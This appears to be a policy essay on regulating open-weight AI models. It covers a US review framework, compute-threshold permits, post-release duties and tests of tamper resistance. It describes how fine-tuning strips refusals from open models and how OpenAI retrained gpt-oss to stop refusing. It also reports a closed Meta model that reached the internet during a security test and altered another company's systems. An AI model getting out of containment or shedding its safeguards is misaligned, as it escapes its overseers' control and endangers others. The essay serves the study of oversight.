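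Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who are meant to get the model early and fix their systems. News reports often wrongly describe this as a month before public release. The sequence suits a company that sells access, since it can add customers in stages. A publisher of weights could offer the same partners a hosted preview first, but once the files are public it can no longer limit who has the model.

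Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause covers publication and distribution as well as development and release, so it clearly includes open weights. But it only limits how officials may interpret that one section. It does not prohibit permits under other laws, and a later part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the president could not have created a compulsory permit this way anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow one.

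Some critics think the government has created a licensing system anyway. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner points to the export control order against Anthropic, which came ten days after the executive order, and to OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 two weeks later. He concludes that a company that has seen this happen to a competitor will not feel free to refuse a review. That seems right for the leading closed developers, but he gives no example of officials holding up an open-weight release.

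The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) more readily accepts the description of the review as voluntary. It warns that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly or if 30 days is too short.

### The August framework

Officials previewed the framework's details for companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI at the White House on 4 August but did not publish them. Everything known about the framework therefore comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't make clear what counts as either. The framework excludes open models and adds that nothing in it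 should be read as restricting them once they are released.

A company submitting a closed model keeps it in a high-security environment during the review, limits its own employees' access and records who uses it. Officials want to see a version as close to launch as possible. Publishers of open weights avoid these requirements, and Fortune (2026) reported that some people thought the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. It also found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could choose to submit a model.

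The reported definition also does not seem to require a second review if Larch submits a model as a closed product and publishes the weights six months later.

Reports differ on whether the exclusion includes foreign models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for models made by US companies, while other accounts describe one for open models generally. The difference probably matters little, since Chinese laboratories would be unlikely to volunteer for review. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

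### The dispute over leaving open models out

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. They were fighting possible restrictions on Chinese open models and, in his view, won more than they should have. His best argument, in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), compares two versions of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, which was closed, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should exempt version 1.2 from tests that version 1.1 would face.

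MacCarthy is less convincing on the objection that users can remove an open model's safeguards. He replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning the model or by training another model on its outputs. But the developer of a closed model can watch for both and close the accounts involved. MacCarthy also accepts that a review needs the power to ban models that fail it. He would enforce a ban through download sites and cloud companies, and he concedes that US law cannot easily reach those abroad.

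Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the exclusion in a 2026 Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke*. He argues that users will turn a published model into thousands of variants, so a federal test of the original could be out of date within days and still make people think the government had approved the model. He expects compulsory tests to grow into licensing, which large companies could afford more easily than small ones, and thinks China would gain if American open models took longer to release. He wants open-weight developers to publish evaluations others can repeat instead, and officials to test the finished systems that connect a model to passwords, browsers and live networks.

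Oktenli is right that a good test result goes out of date quickly, because somebody may later make the model more dangerous. But a bad result stays valid much longer. If officials find that the original model can break into well-defended networks, most of its variants probably can too. That makes the test worth running before publication, when the developer can still decide not to publish the weights. His worry about small developers is reasonable, but a review limited to state-of-the-art models would affect few of them.

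The administration seems to have had doubts. At the 4 August meeting, officials said they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level abilities. Including them would have brought them into a voluntary review without creating a permit.

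Since then the administration has not publicly confirmed any change. In September a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the framework published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The text was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) included the question of which models it covers. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

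## At which steps would a permit stop publication?

If Congress required a permit, a developer that wanted to publish weights could complete most of the application. It would mainly struggle to meet the duties that continue after release, because many of them are written for a developer that still controls the model. The most detailed scheme to test this on is the bill in the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024). According to *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the bill would have required separate permits for hardware, training, possession of weights and deployment.

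### The compute trigger in numbers

Every permit rule needs a trigger, which decides which models it covers. Training compute is the usual choice because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses at each step), and D is the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Running the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

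Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) uses all 405 billion of its parameters at every step and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion). DeepSeek-V3, from the same year, uses only 37 billion parameters at a time and took less than a tenth as many operations to train. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the figures for two newer open-weight models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash.

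| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | No, by about 3% | No |

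V4-Pro's estimated training compute is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, too close to tell whether the model crossed it. Training on two trillion more tokens would have put it over. Counting the later stages of its training might also put it over. In those stages, DeepSeek trained specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. Whether V4-Pro needed a permit could therefore depend on whether the law counts those stages, as the FRONTIER Act would.

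None of the four comes near 10^26, the threshold in the American state laws and most of the bills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters. At that size, Kimi K3 would have passed 10^25 after about 16 trillion tokens, half as many as V4-Pro was trained on, but would have needed about 160 trillion to pass 10^26. Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would have needed about 400 trillion. Later training could add a good deal to these totals, but a permit at 10^26 might well not have applied to any of these models.

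Proposals for international agreements often set lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Three would start licensing or monitoring at 10^22 or 10^25 operations. The strictest would prohibit training above 10^24, which would have ruled out every model in the table.

### What a compute threshold misses

Developers keep getting the same ability from less compute. V4-Flash took less compute than DeepSeek-V3 by this estimate, yet its base version beat V3.2, an improved V3, on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. A few months later, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that a new base model performed about as well as V4-Pro's with far fewer active parameters. A fixed threshold therefore lets through increasingly capable models every year. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its threshold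 but not lower it, so the official could exempt models that had become harmless but could not add small ones that had become dangerous.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, lets a developer benefit from computation that somebody else paid for. Thinking Machines Lab used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). The computation Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5 would not normally count toward Inkling's total. Published weights make distillation easier, because the original model's developer can't notice an unusual number of requests and close the account.

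When someone fine-tunes another developer's model, a permit law has to specify whose operations count toward the threshold. Fortune also reported that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. If the law counts only the operations used for fine-tuning, a company can improve a very capable open model and stay far below the threshold. If the law adds the original developer's operations, anyone who fine-tunes a model above the threshold needs a permit, even a student who does it over a weekend. The EU's one-third rule avoids covering such small changes by setting a minimum size for the modification, but hardly anybody reaches that minimum.

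The computation a model uses when answering also matters, because many models can answer harder questions if they reason for longer, or if they make many attempts and select the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that does more work per answer. However, a model at the level of GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times its normal computation, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), though developers are improving the methods quickly. The same essay suggests covering all models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers trained them to benefit from long reasoning. That rule would add both V4 models.

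Open weights make this harder for the regulator because a developer cannot limit how long a published model works on a request, as a company that sells access can. A rich user could run the model published by Larch, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, a hundred times longer than Larch intended. The regulator would therefore have to test the model with the most computation such a user could afford.

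Regulators also depend on developers to report their own training compute totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to check them. Publication helps a little, since anyone can work out the number of active parameters from the published files, but regulators still have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens.

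Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are useful for a first screening but insufficient on their own, which seems right. Compute is the only usual trigger that a developer can check before paying for training. But a permit based on compute alone would miss some of the more capable open-weight models and might delay others that pose little danger.

### Capability and revenue triggers

A capability trigger addresses the danger directly by covering any model that can, for example, find and exploit serious software flaws. But a developer may not know that it needs a permit until it has trained and tested the model, and it may disagree with the government about the result. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that people familiar with the White House's voluntary review framework expected companies and officials to interpret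 its phrase "state-of-the-art" differently.

That phrase would cause a further problem if the government extended the framework to open weights. The best open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, so they might never count as state of the art, even when they had the abilities that made a closed model subject to review a few months earlier. The requirement for a publication permit should depend on a fixed level of ability. Officials could raise that level as defences improve, but it should not rise automatically when a competitor releases a new model.

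The Center for AI Policy's bill combined the two triggers. It would have required developers to test monthly any model trained with at least 10^24 operations, and to stop training and report to the agency if the model scored 80% on any of a set of benchmarks. This works reasonably well while the developer has the only copy. After publication, somebody else's fine-tuned version can pass 80% unnoticed while the developer's monthly tests of its own copy still give the same score.

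Revenue triggers protect small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of danger, especially for open-weight models, where much of the income goes to other companies. Soon after Moonshot published Kimi K3, seven providers were selling access to it through the online marketplace OpenRouter (Willison, 2026). A developer could earn almost nothing from a widely used model. Spending on AI is a better test of whether a developer can afford the paperwork, although it doesn't measure danger either.

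### The application

Larch could supply most of what an authority would ask for, such as its identity, a description of the training data, test results and a plan for keeping the weights secure until release. It could also hand over the weights, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require on request, since it plans to publish them anyway. Open developers already produce some of these documents. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Swiss consortium behind the Apertus models published a summary of its training data and a document on transparency and copyright, both prepared for the EU's rules.

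An open release would be easier to license in one respect. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have required developers to reapply whenever they substantially changed a model. Companies that sell access update their models often and might have needed several permits a year, whereas Larch would have needed a new one only when it published new weights. The bill gave panels of three officials 60 days to decide, a delay that open developers could bear as well as closed ones. It also provided for exempting open-source developers from the application fee.

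But two features of that bill would have been nearly impossible to combine with publication. A deployment permit covered a specific set of users, and the developer had to reapply if that set changed substantially. Larch could describe its users only as "everyone". An authority could solve this by issuing a permit for unrestricted release, an option that Mowshowitz thought sensible. The permit to possess weights is harder to reconcile with publication. One criterion for it was whether the developer limited access to people who held permits of their own. Applied strictly, this criterion would have required everyone who downloaded Larch's model to get the agency's approval first, so Larch could have shared its weights with approved laboratories but not with the public.

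### The safety standard

Mowshowitz counted eight criteria for deployment in the bill and concluded that an open-weight model would fail five of them. The developer could not trace the model's use, keep it out of countries without adequate AI laws, prevent later changes that made it riskier, or monitor it and shut it down. The fifth criterion required evidence that the model was "robustly aligned", meaning that it would reliably behave as intended, and he thought the model would fail because users could remove the training that made it behave that way. The other three criteria concern what the model can do, such as help build a biological weapon or spread copies of itself.

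He supports strict rules for advanced AI and inferred that publishing the weights of any "high-concern" model would have to be illegal. The bill is less strict. It rules out automatic decisions and requires officials to consider both the benefits of open development and the risk that nobody could withdraw a dangerous model.

The inference is too strong, because the bill's high-concern category also included models near the frontier whose dangers nobody yet understood. If tests showed that one of these models was fairly harmless, officials could approve it despite its poor scores on monitoring and control. He is probably right that no honest reading of the criteria would allow publication of a model that officials already know is dangerous.

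Whether a permit would stop publication therefore depends heavily on the wording of the standard. An open-weight developer can rarely show that its safeguards will hold, but for many models it may be able to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability even without safeguards. A third possible standard weighs benefits against risks, as the FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk does. Officials could then approve publication of a somewhat risky model that hospitals and researchers badly needed. An authority would have little established practice to draw on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reviewed practice in the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release advanced models openly.

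### Duties after release

**Monitoring users.** Larch could not meet a general duty to know its users and watch what they do. It could keep some record of who downloads the model from its own page. The Apertus developers use a gated download, which records that each person has accepted their acceptable-use policy. But the weights' Apache 2.0 licence lets recipients pass copies on, and anyone who gets a copy that way never sees the gate. The Center for AI Policy denied in a letter to Reason magazine that its bill would have forced all open-source projects to track their users. The denial is correct for less capable models, which needed no permit, but knowing customers' real identities was one of the criteria for a permit to hold high-concern weights.

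A workable rule would place the monitoring duty on the companies that run the model for others. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI at the point of use and found that commercial providers already had the basic technology for fifteen. A hosting company's controls can survive fine-tuning, unlike the controls inside a model. The permit could also require Larch to bind large hosts by contract. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in revenue to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use, and Moonshot could add reporting duties to that agreement. Neither approach covers people who run the model on their own machines.

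**Reporting incidents.** Larch can meet this duty if it applies only to what Larch knows. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit starts when a developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred, and members of the public could send in their own reports. But some of the bill's incident categories would make little sense after publication. One covers unauthorized access to a model's weights or modification of them, and Larch would already have allowed everyone to access and modify them. A better rule for open weights would require the developer to run a public reporting channel and pass on the reports it receives.

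**Patching.** A duty to fix a fault in every copy would amount to a ban, because developers can't change copies that other people have downloaded. They could still publish weights if the permit only required them to release a corrected version promptly and tell the known hosts about it. Many commercial users would probably switch to the corrected version, since they would lose little by doing so, but anyone who preferred the model with the fault would keep the old one.

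**Withdrawing and shutting down.** As with the AI Kill Switch Act, Larch can comply if the duty covers only its own service and download page, but a duty to recall or disable every copy would amount to a ban on publication. The Center for AI Policy's bill would also have let the president seize model weights in an emergency, but this would achieve very little once the weights were on thousands of private computers.

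These rewritten duties are much weaker than the originals. If an authority accepts them, it gives up most of its control after release, so it should ask for stronger evidence beforehand. Otherwise, it should say openly that it forbids publication above a certain level of danger, so that developers don't spend months applying for permits they can't get.

### Responsibility for modified models

Nobel and colleagues describe how criminals built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails, on the open model GPT-J. A permit has to specify whether the original developer is responsible for that kind of use.

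The Center for AI Policy's bill could have stopped developers from publishing model weights without formally banning it. Developers would have faced strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even if nobody proved carelessness, and the bill expressly ruled out open-source release as a defence. The agency could also have required insurance. An insurer would have to price harm from versions that strangers might make years later, and for a very capable model it might refuse cover or charge more than the developer could pay.

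The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has proposed a softer rule that would require developers to take "all reasonable measures" to prevent harmful retraining. Larch could at least try to comply with this rule. But the phrase would be hard to apply until regulators had decided which measures work. A court might also read it as requiring Larch not to publish, since keeping the weights private is surely the most effective measure.

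A third option is to make each person who modifies a model responsible for their changes. This is the fairest rule for ordinary businesses, which officials can identify and fine, but it does little about people who publish altered versions under false names.

An authority might also order Larch to forbid harmful uses in its licence terms, but Larch would then have to give up the standard open-source licences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the Open Source Initiative's definition does not let an approved licence, such as MIT or Apache, restrict a program's field of use. It also points out that copyright may not protect weights, because no human wrote them. If courts agree, Larch could still sue someone who had accepted the terms as a contract, but it would have a weaker case against someone who got the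 weights elsewhere.

### Penalties

Daily fines and the loss of a permit do little once the weights are public, so the threatened penalty has to be large enough to make the developer apply for a permit before publishing and comply if it is refused.

Mowshowitz noticed a flaw in the Center for AI Policy's bill. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would have been a misdemeanour, with up to a year in prison, while training one after officials had refused permission would have been a felony. A developer that expected a refusal would therefore have risked a lighter penalty by never applying. The flaw matters more for an open developer, which only has to publish the weights once. The misdemeanour would also have applied to ordinary users, so anyone who ran an unapproved model at home could have committed a crime, though prosecutors would presumably have ignored nearly all such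 cases.

### What registration costs and when it becomes a permit

Registration avoids most of these difficulties because it requires developers only to provide information. The burden depends on who has to register. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large private developer would have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. The developer would also have to renew the statement every year and pay a fee to cover the government's expenses. This would be trivial for a company the size of Meta. A start-up would need a few hours of a lawyer's time, and some of its investors might dislike being named in a government file.

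A university has no owners to list, and it already has a legal office and a permanent address. Its main difficulties would be finding somebody to sign for the model and, in a joint project, agreeing with the other institutions on which of them was the developer. University lawyers tend to be cautious, so a form that takes an hour to complete could hold up a release for weeks. However, few universities could afford to train a model above 10^25 operations, so a threshold that high would exempt nearly all of them.

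An anonymous group cannot register without giving up its anonymity. EleutherAI, which published GPT-J in 2021, began as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord, some of whom used pseudonyms. By the formula above, training GPT-J took only about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, far below any threshold in force. Groups like this rarely have the money for frontier training, so a register of original developers would seldom affect them, but a register of derivative models often would, because pseudonymous volunteers make many of the altered versions. Some would stop publishing and others would ignore the rule, and people who remove safeguards for criminal purposes would be the least likely to register.

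A rule requires registration rather than a permit if Larch may publish its model the same day it files a complete and truthful form, whatever officials think of the model.

Small changes in drafting can turn a registration requirement into a permit. If the registration takes effect only when an official accepts it, Larch has to wait, and a short-staffed office can delay publication without refusing it. If the form must include a certificate from a government-approved auditor, the auditor in effect issues the permit. Registration also works as a permit if officials can suspend it before release because they are worried about the model, or can set a fee so high that only the largest companies can pay it.

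Informal pressure can have a similar effect. Ramkumar reported that industry executives described skipping the White House's voluntary review as risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns. If officials telephoned registered developers and asked them to wait, many would probably agree. To keep registration from becoming a permit, a legislature could make a complete filing take effect immediately and require officials who want to stop a release to use a separate power, with stated grounds and a deadline.

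## Could an open-weight model pass a regulator's safety test?

The usual safety test can't supply the stronger evidence an authority would need before publication. Testers normally send a finished model a set of dangerous requests and count how often it refuses. That count is of little use for judging published weights, because a criminal can alter them before making such requests.

Refusals are cheap to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed them from all 21 open-weight models they tried, with little loss of general ability. Casper and colleagues think such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against models that resist better than most.

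But a model stripped of its safeguards may answer a dangerous question without giving useful help. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. A regulator would also need to know whether the instructions would have worked and whether Yoon could have found them elsewhere.

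### Worst reachable capability and marginal risk

Those two doubts correspond to two quantities. The worst reachable capability is the best performance on a dangerous task that anyone could get out of the weights by modifying them. It depends on the attacker's budget, B:

W(B) = the highest score that any modification costing at most B can reach

Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people with off-the-shelf tools to groups with as much money and expertise as a developer. Because altered versions spread, B should be the budget of the richest likely attacker, not a typical user's.

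Nobody can measure W(B) directly. Testers try some modifications and record the best score, which is a lower bound because a more skilled attacker might do better. Tse and colleagues write that tampering tests give an upper bound on what people could extract from the weights, but this is true only if the testers are at least as good as the attackers.

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what would have happened anyway:

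Marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A model can score high on a test of dangerous capabilities but add little risk when released, for instance if the same people already have access to an equally capable model.

### The six steps of a marginal-risk assessment

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a procedure adapted from computer security. One of their examples is an attacker who uses a model to find flaws in software.

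1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency would use a model differently.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have had automated tools for finding flaws for many years.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies run the same tools on their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with older tools, web searches or closed models.
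5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, including with AI of their own.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. In this example, the assessor assumes that defenders will keep better access to good tools than attackers have.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in this case. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images, because they saw no good defence and open image models let people with little skill make pictures of a particular person. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six studies incomplete. They said that none of those six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though they didn't call the studies wrong.

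The conclusion about software flaws dates from early 2024 and relied partly on a lack of evidence that criminals were using open models in this way. Open models have since become much better at hacking, so an authority would have to repeat the last three steps for every important release. Officials also couldn't reach a decision from the procedure alone. Kapoor and colleagues say that it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

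The result depends heavily on the comparison in step 4. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. An assessor who assumes that closed models are safe will therefore blame open ones for risks that already exist. A fair comparison measures open models against the misuse that is possible with closed ones, allowing for the accounts that developers catch and close.

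A comparison with other open models has a worse problem, because small increases add up. Suppose officials approve any model that scores at most four points above the best existing open model on a test of weapons-related biology. Ten developers then publish models one after another, each scoring three points higher than the last. The best open model's score has risen by 30 points, and the officials never had grounds to refuse anyone. OpenAI's researchers warned of this in the study described below, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

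This objection seems to rule out marginal risk as the only standard. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids the problem, since it doesn't let a developer cite a rival's model as an existing source of the same information. An authority could also compare every release with what was available on one fixed date, or set an absolute limit that applies whatever else is on the market.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

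OpenAI made the best-documented attempt to measure both quantities when it tried to make its own model dangerous before publishing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, who could not have trained such a model from scratch. The researchers acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's best internal training methods.

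OpenAI researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, with access to a computer terminal.

The threshold for judging the results was OpenAI's "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so a retrained gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would presumably be below it too.

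Retraining considerably improved the model's performance in biology, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On OpenAI's four internal tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It could not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. On most of the internal tests, at least one other open model already matched or nearly matched the unmodified gpt-oss.

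The team also retrained the model on 264 problems from hacking competitions, but any improvement on professional-level problems was within the margin of error. They estimated that the model would have needed 367 attempts per professional-level problem to solve three-quarters of them. Without hints, both the model and o3 failed every exercise on a simulated network. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, rather than because of the hacking itself.

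OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but would not advance the frontier, and it released the weights.

This was a serious test, but it had limits. The team didn't retrain the rival open models, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what they could already do in biology. In hacking, it compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it didn't measure how much risk gpt-oss added beyond that from other open models. Its training data was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. OpenAI also designed the test, ran it and decided what to do about the result.

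The reassuring result on hacking probably no longer holds for newer models either. Weak general skills held gpt-oss back, and models have improved greatly at long tasks since 2025. An attacker who retrained one of the best open models of late 2026 would start with a much more capable model. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

Few developers had followed OpenAI's example by October 2025. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most-downloaded 2025 model from each of ten leading publishers, and only gpt-oss came with a report on tampering tests. The other publishers may have run such tests without reporting them, but an authority couldn't grant a permit on that basis.

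### Models that never learned the dangerous material

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether. Anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge must then teach it, whereas a model trained only to refuse still has it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of some models and left the data of another unfiltered. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier rechecked some of these and restored harmless ones. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

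The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, and largely failed. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best existing protections, which developers apply after the main training. Those protections also wore off when the researchers retrained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, but the effects of filtering did not.

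These are the most encouraging results for anyone who wants to publish weights safely, but a regulator should be careful with them. The models were small, handled only text and were weaker than other open models of their size. The test questions were multiple-choice and covered only harmless knowledge related to the real danger.

The attack also took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which might cost around a hundred dollars to rent, while OpenAI's imagined attacker had at least a million. A larger model would cost more to retrain, but this experiment doesn't show whether filtering would withstand a million-dollar attack. O'Brien and colleagues reply that good training material may be harder to obtain than computing power. The harmless dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

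A simpler weakness is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. When the researchers gave the filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. Adding a second kind of protection helped, but no combination withstood both retraining and supplied documents. An open-weight model connected to a search engine may therefore not need as much dangerous knowledge of its own, though its user still has to find the right documents.

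Filtering training data may not suit every danger. It doesn't reliably prevent toxic language, which requires no specialised knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attack and defence require largely the same knowledge. Partial filtering may also achieve little. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without that reduction.

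### Tamper resistance in 2026

Other researchers try to protect a finished model so that retraining can't easily undo its safeguards, but their claims have not held up well. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands of examples of hostile training, but when other teams attack the same methods, the best last only several hundred steps. The models that Hossain and colleagues broke included five with such protections, in versions published by the inventors themselves. An authority should therefore never accept a developer's own test of its safeguards without an outside attempt to break them.

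*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a method that locks a small part of the model, for example by encryption, and leaves the rest open to retraining. The experiments assume an attacker with a small budget who doesn't remove or replace the locked part. An ordinary open release can't guarantee either condition. The method might therefore help with a partly open release, but it can't yet justify a permit to publish all the weights.

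*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes careful selection of training data as a leading method for making models safer when people modify them. But it says researchers still don't know how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering.

### What government testers have measured

Two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), now test open-weight models. Their reports are useful, but they measure less than a permit would require.

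CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai, a Chinese company, published the weights. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. One test had models build attacks from known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the possible goals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved 41% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 57%, both with their outer safeguards switched off.

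GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests. But when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks in building such attacks, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

CAISI didn't test any version with the built-in safeguards removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. This probably matters little for hacking, because the model refused few hacking requests even with its safeguards in place, though further training might still have improved its skills. The gap is large for biology. CAISI recorded whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. An official therefore can't determine from the report how much GLM-5.2 would help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

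UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together during the short period when Moonshot was selling access but had not yet published the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 16 July as the launch date and 27 July as the deadline for publishing the weights. TechInformed reported that the way the model was hosted limited the institutes to a selection of tests, and that their overall estimate relied on a single benchmark and was less precise than usual. The safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting offensive operations.

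According to Hedlin, AISI put leading open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. AISI planned its fuller tests of Kimi K3 for after the weights were public, but a permit authority would have to do such tests before then. It would need the weights themselves, because testers who only have access through a developer's servers usually can't alter a model as an attacker would. It would probably also need more than eleven days.

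Some developers do allow more time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.AI said its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks. Z.AI let selected security partners examine the model first. In November it signed the framework by Tse and colleagues, which treats hostile retraining tests as necessary before an open release.

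### A standard that officials could defend

Among possible permit standards, current science best supports requiring that a model lack a specified dangerous ability, even after a determined attempt to add it. For unrestricted release, Tse and colleagues similarly require the remaining risk to be acceptable for both the original model and altered versions.

Suppose that officials set the limit at 60 on a test of skills needed to make a biological weapon. Larch, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, has a model that scores 35 as trained and 44 after Larch's own hostile retraining. An outside laboratory with the weights and a large budget gets the model to 48. If the officials add 10 points for what both teams may have missed, the total is 58 and Larch may publish. If they add 15, the total is 63 and they would refuse. No research yet shows which margin is right, so the officials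 should acknowledge that their choice reflects how cautious they want to be.

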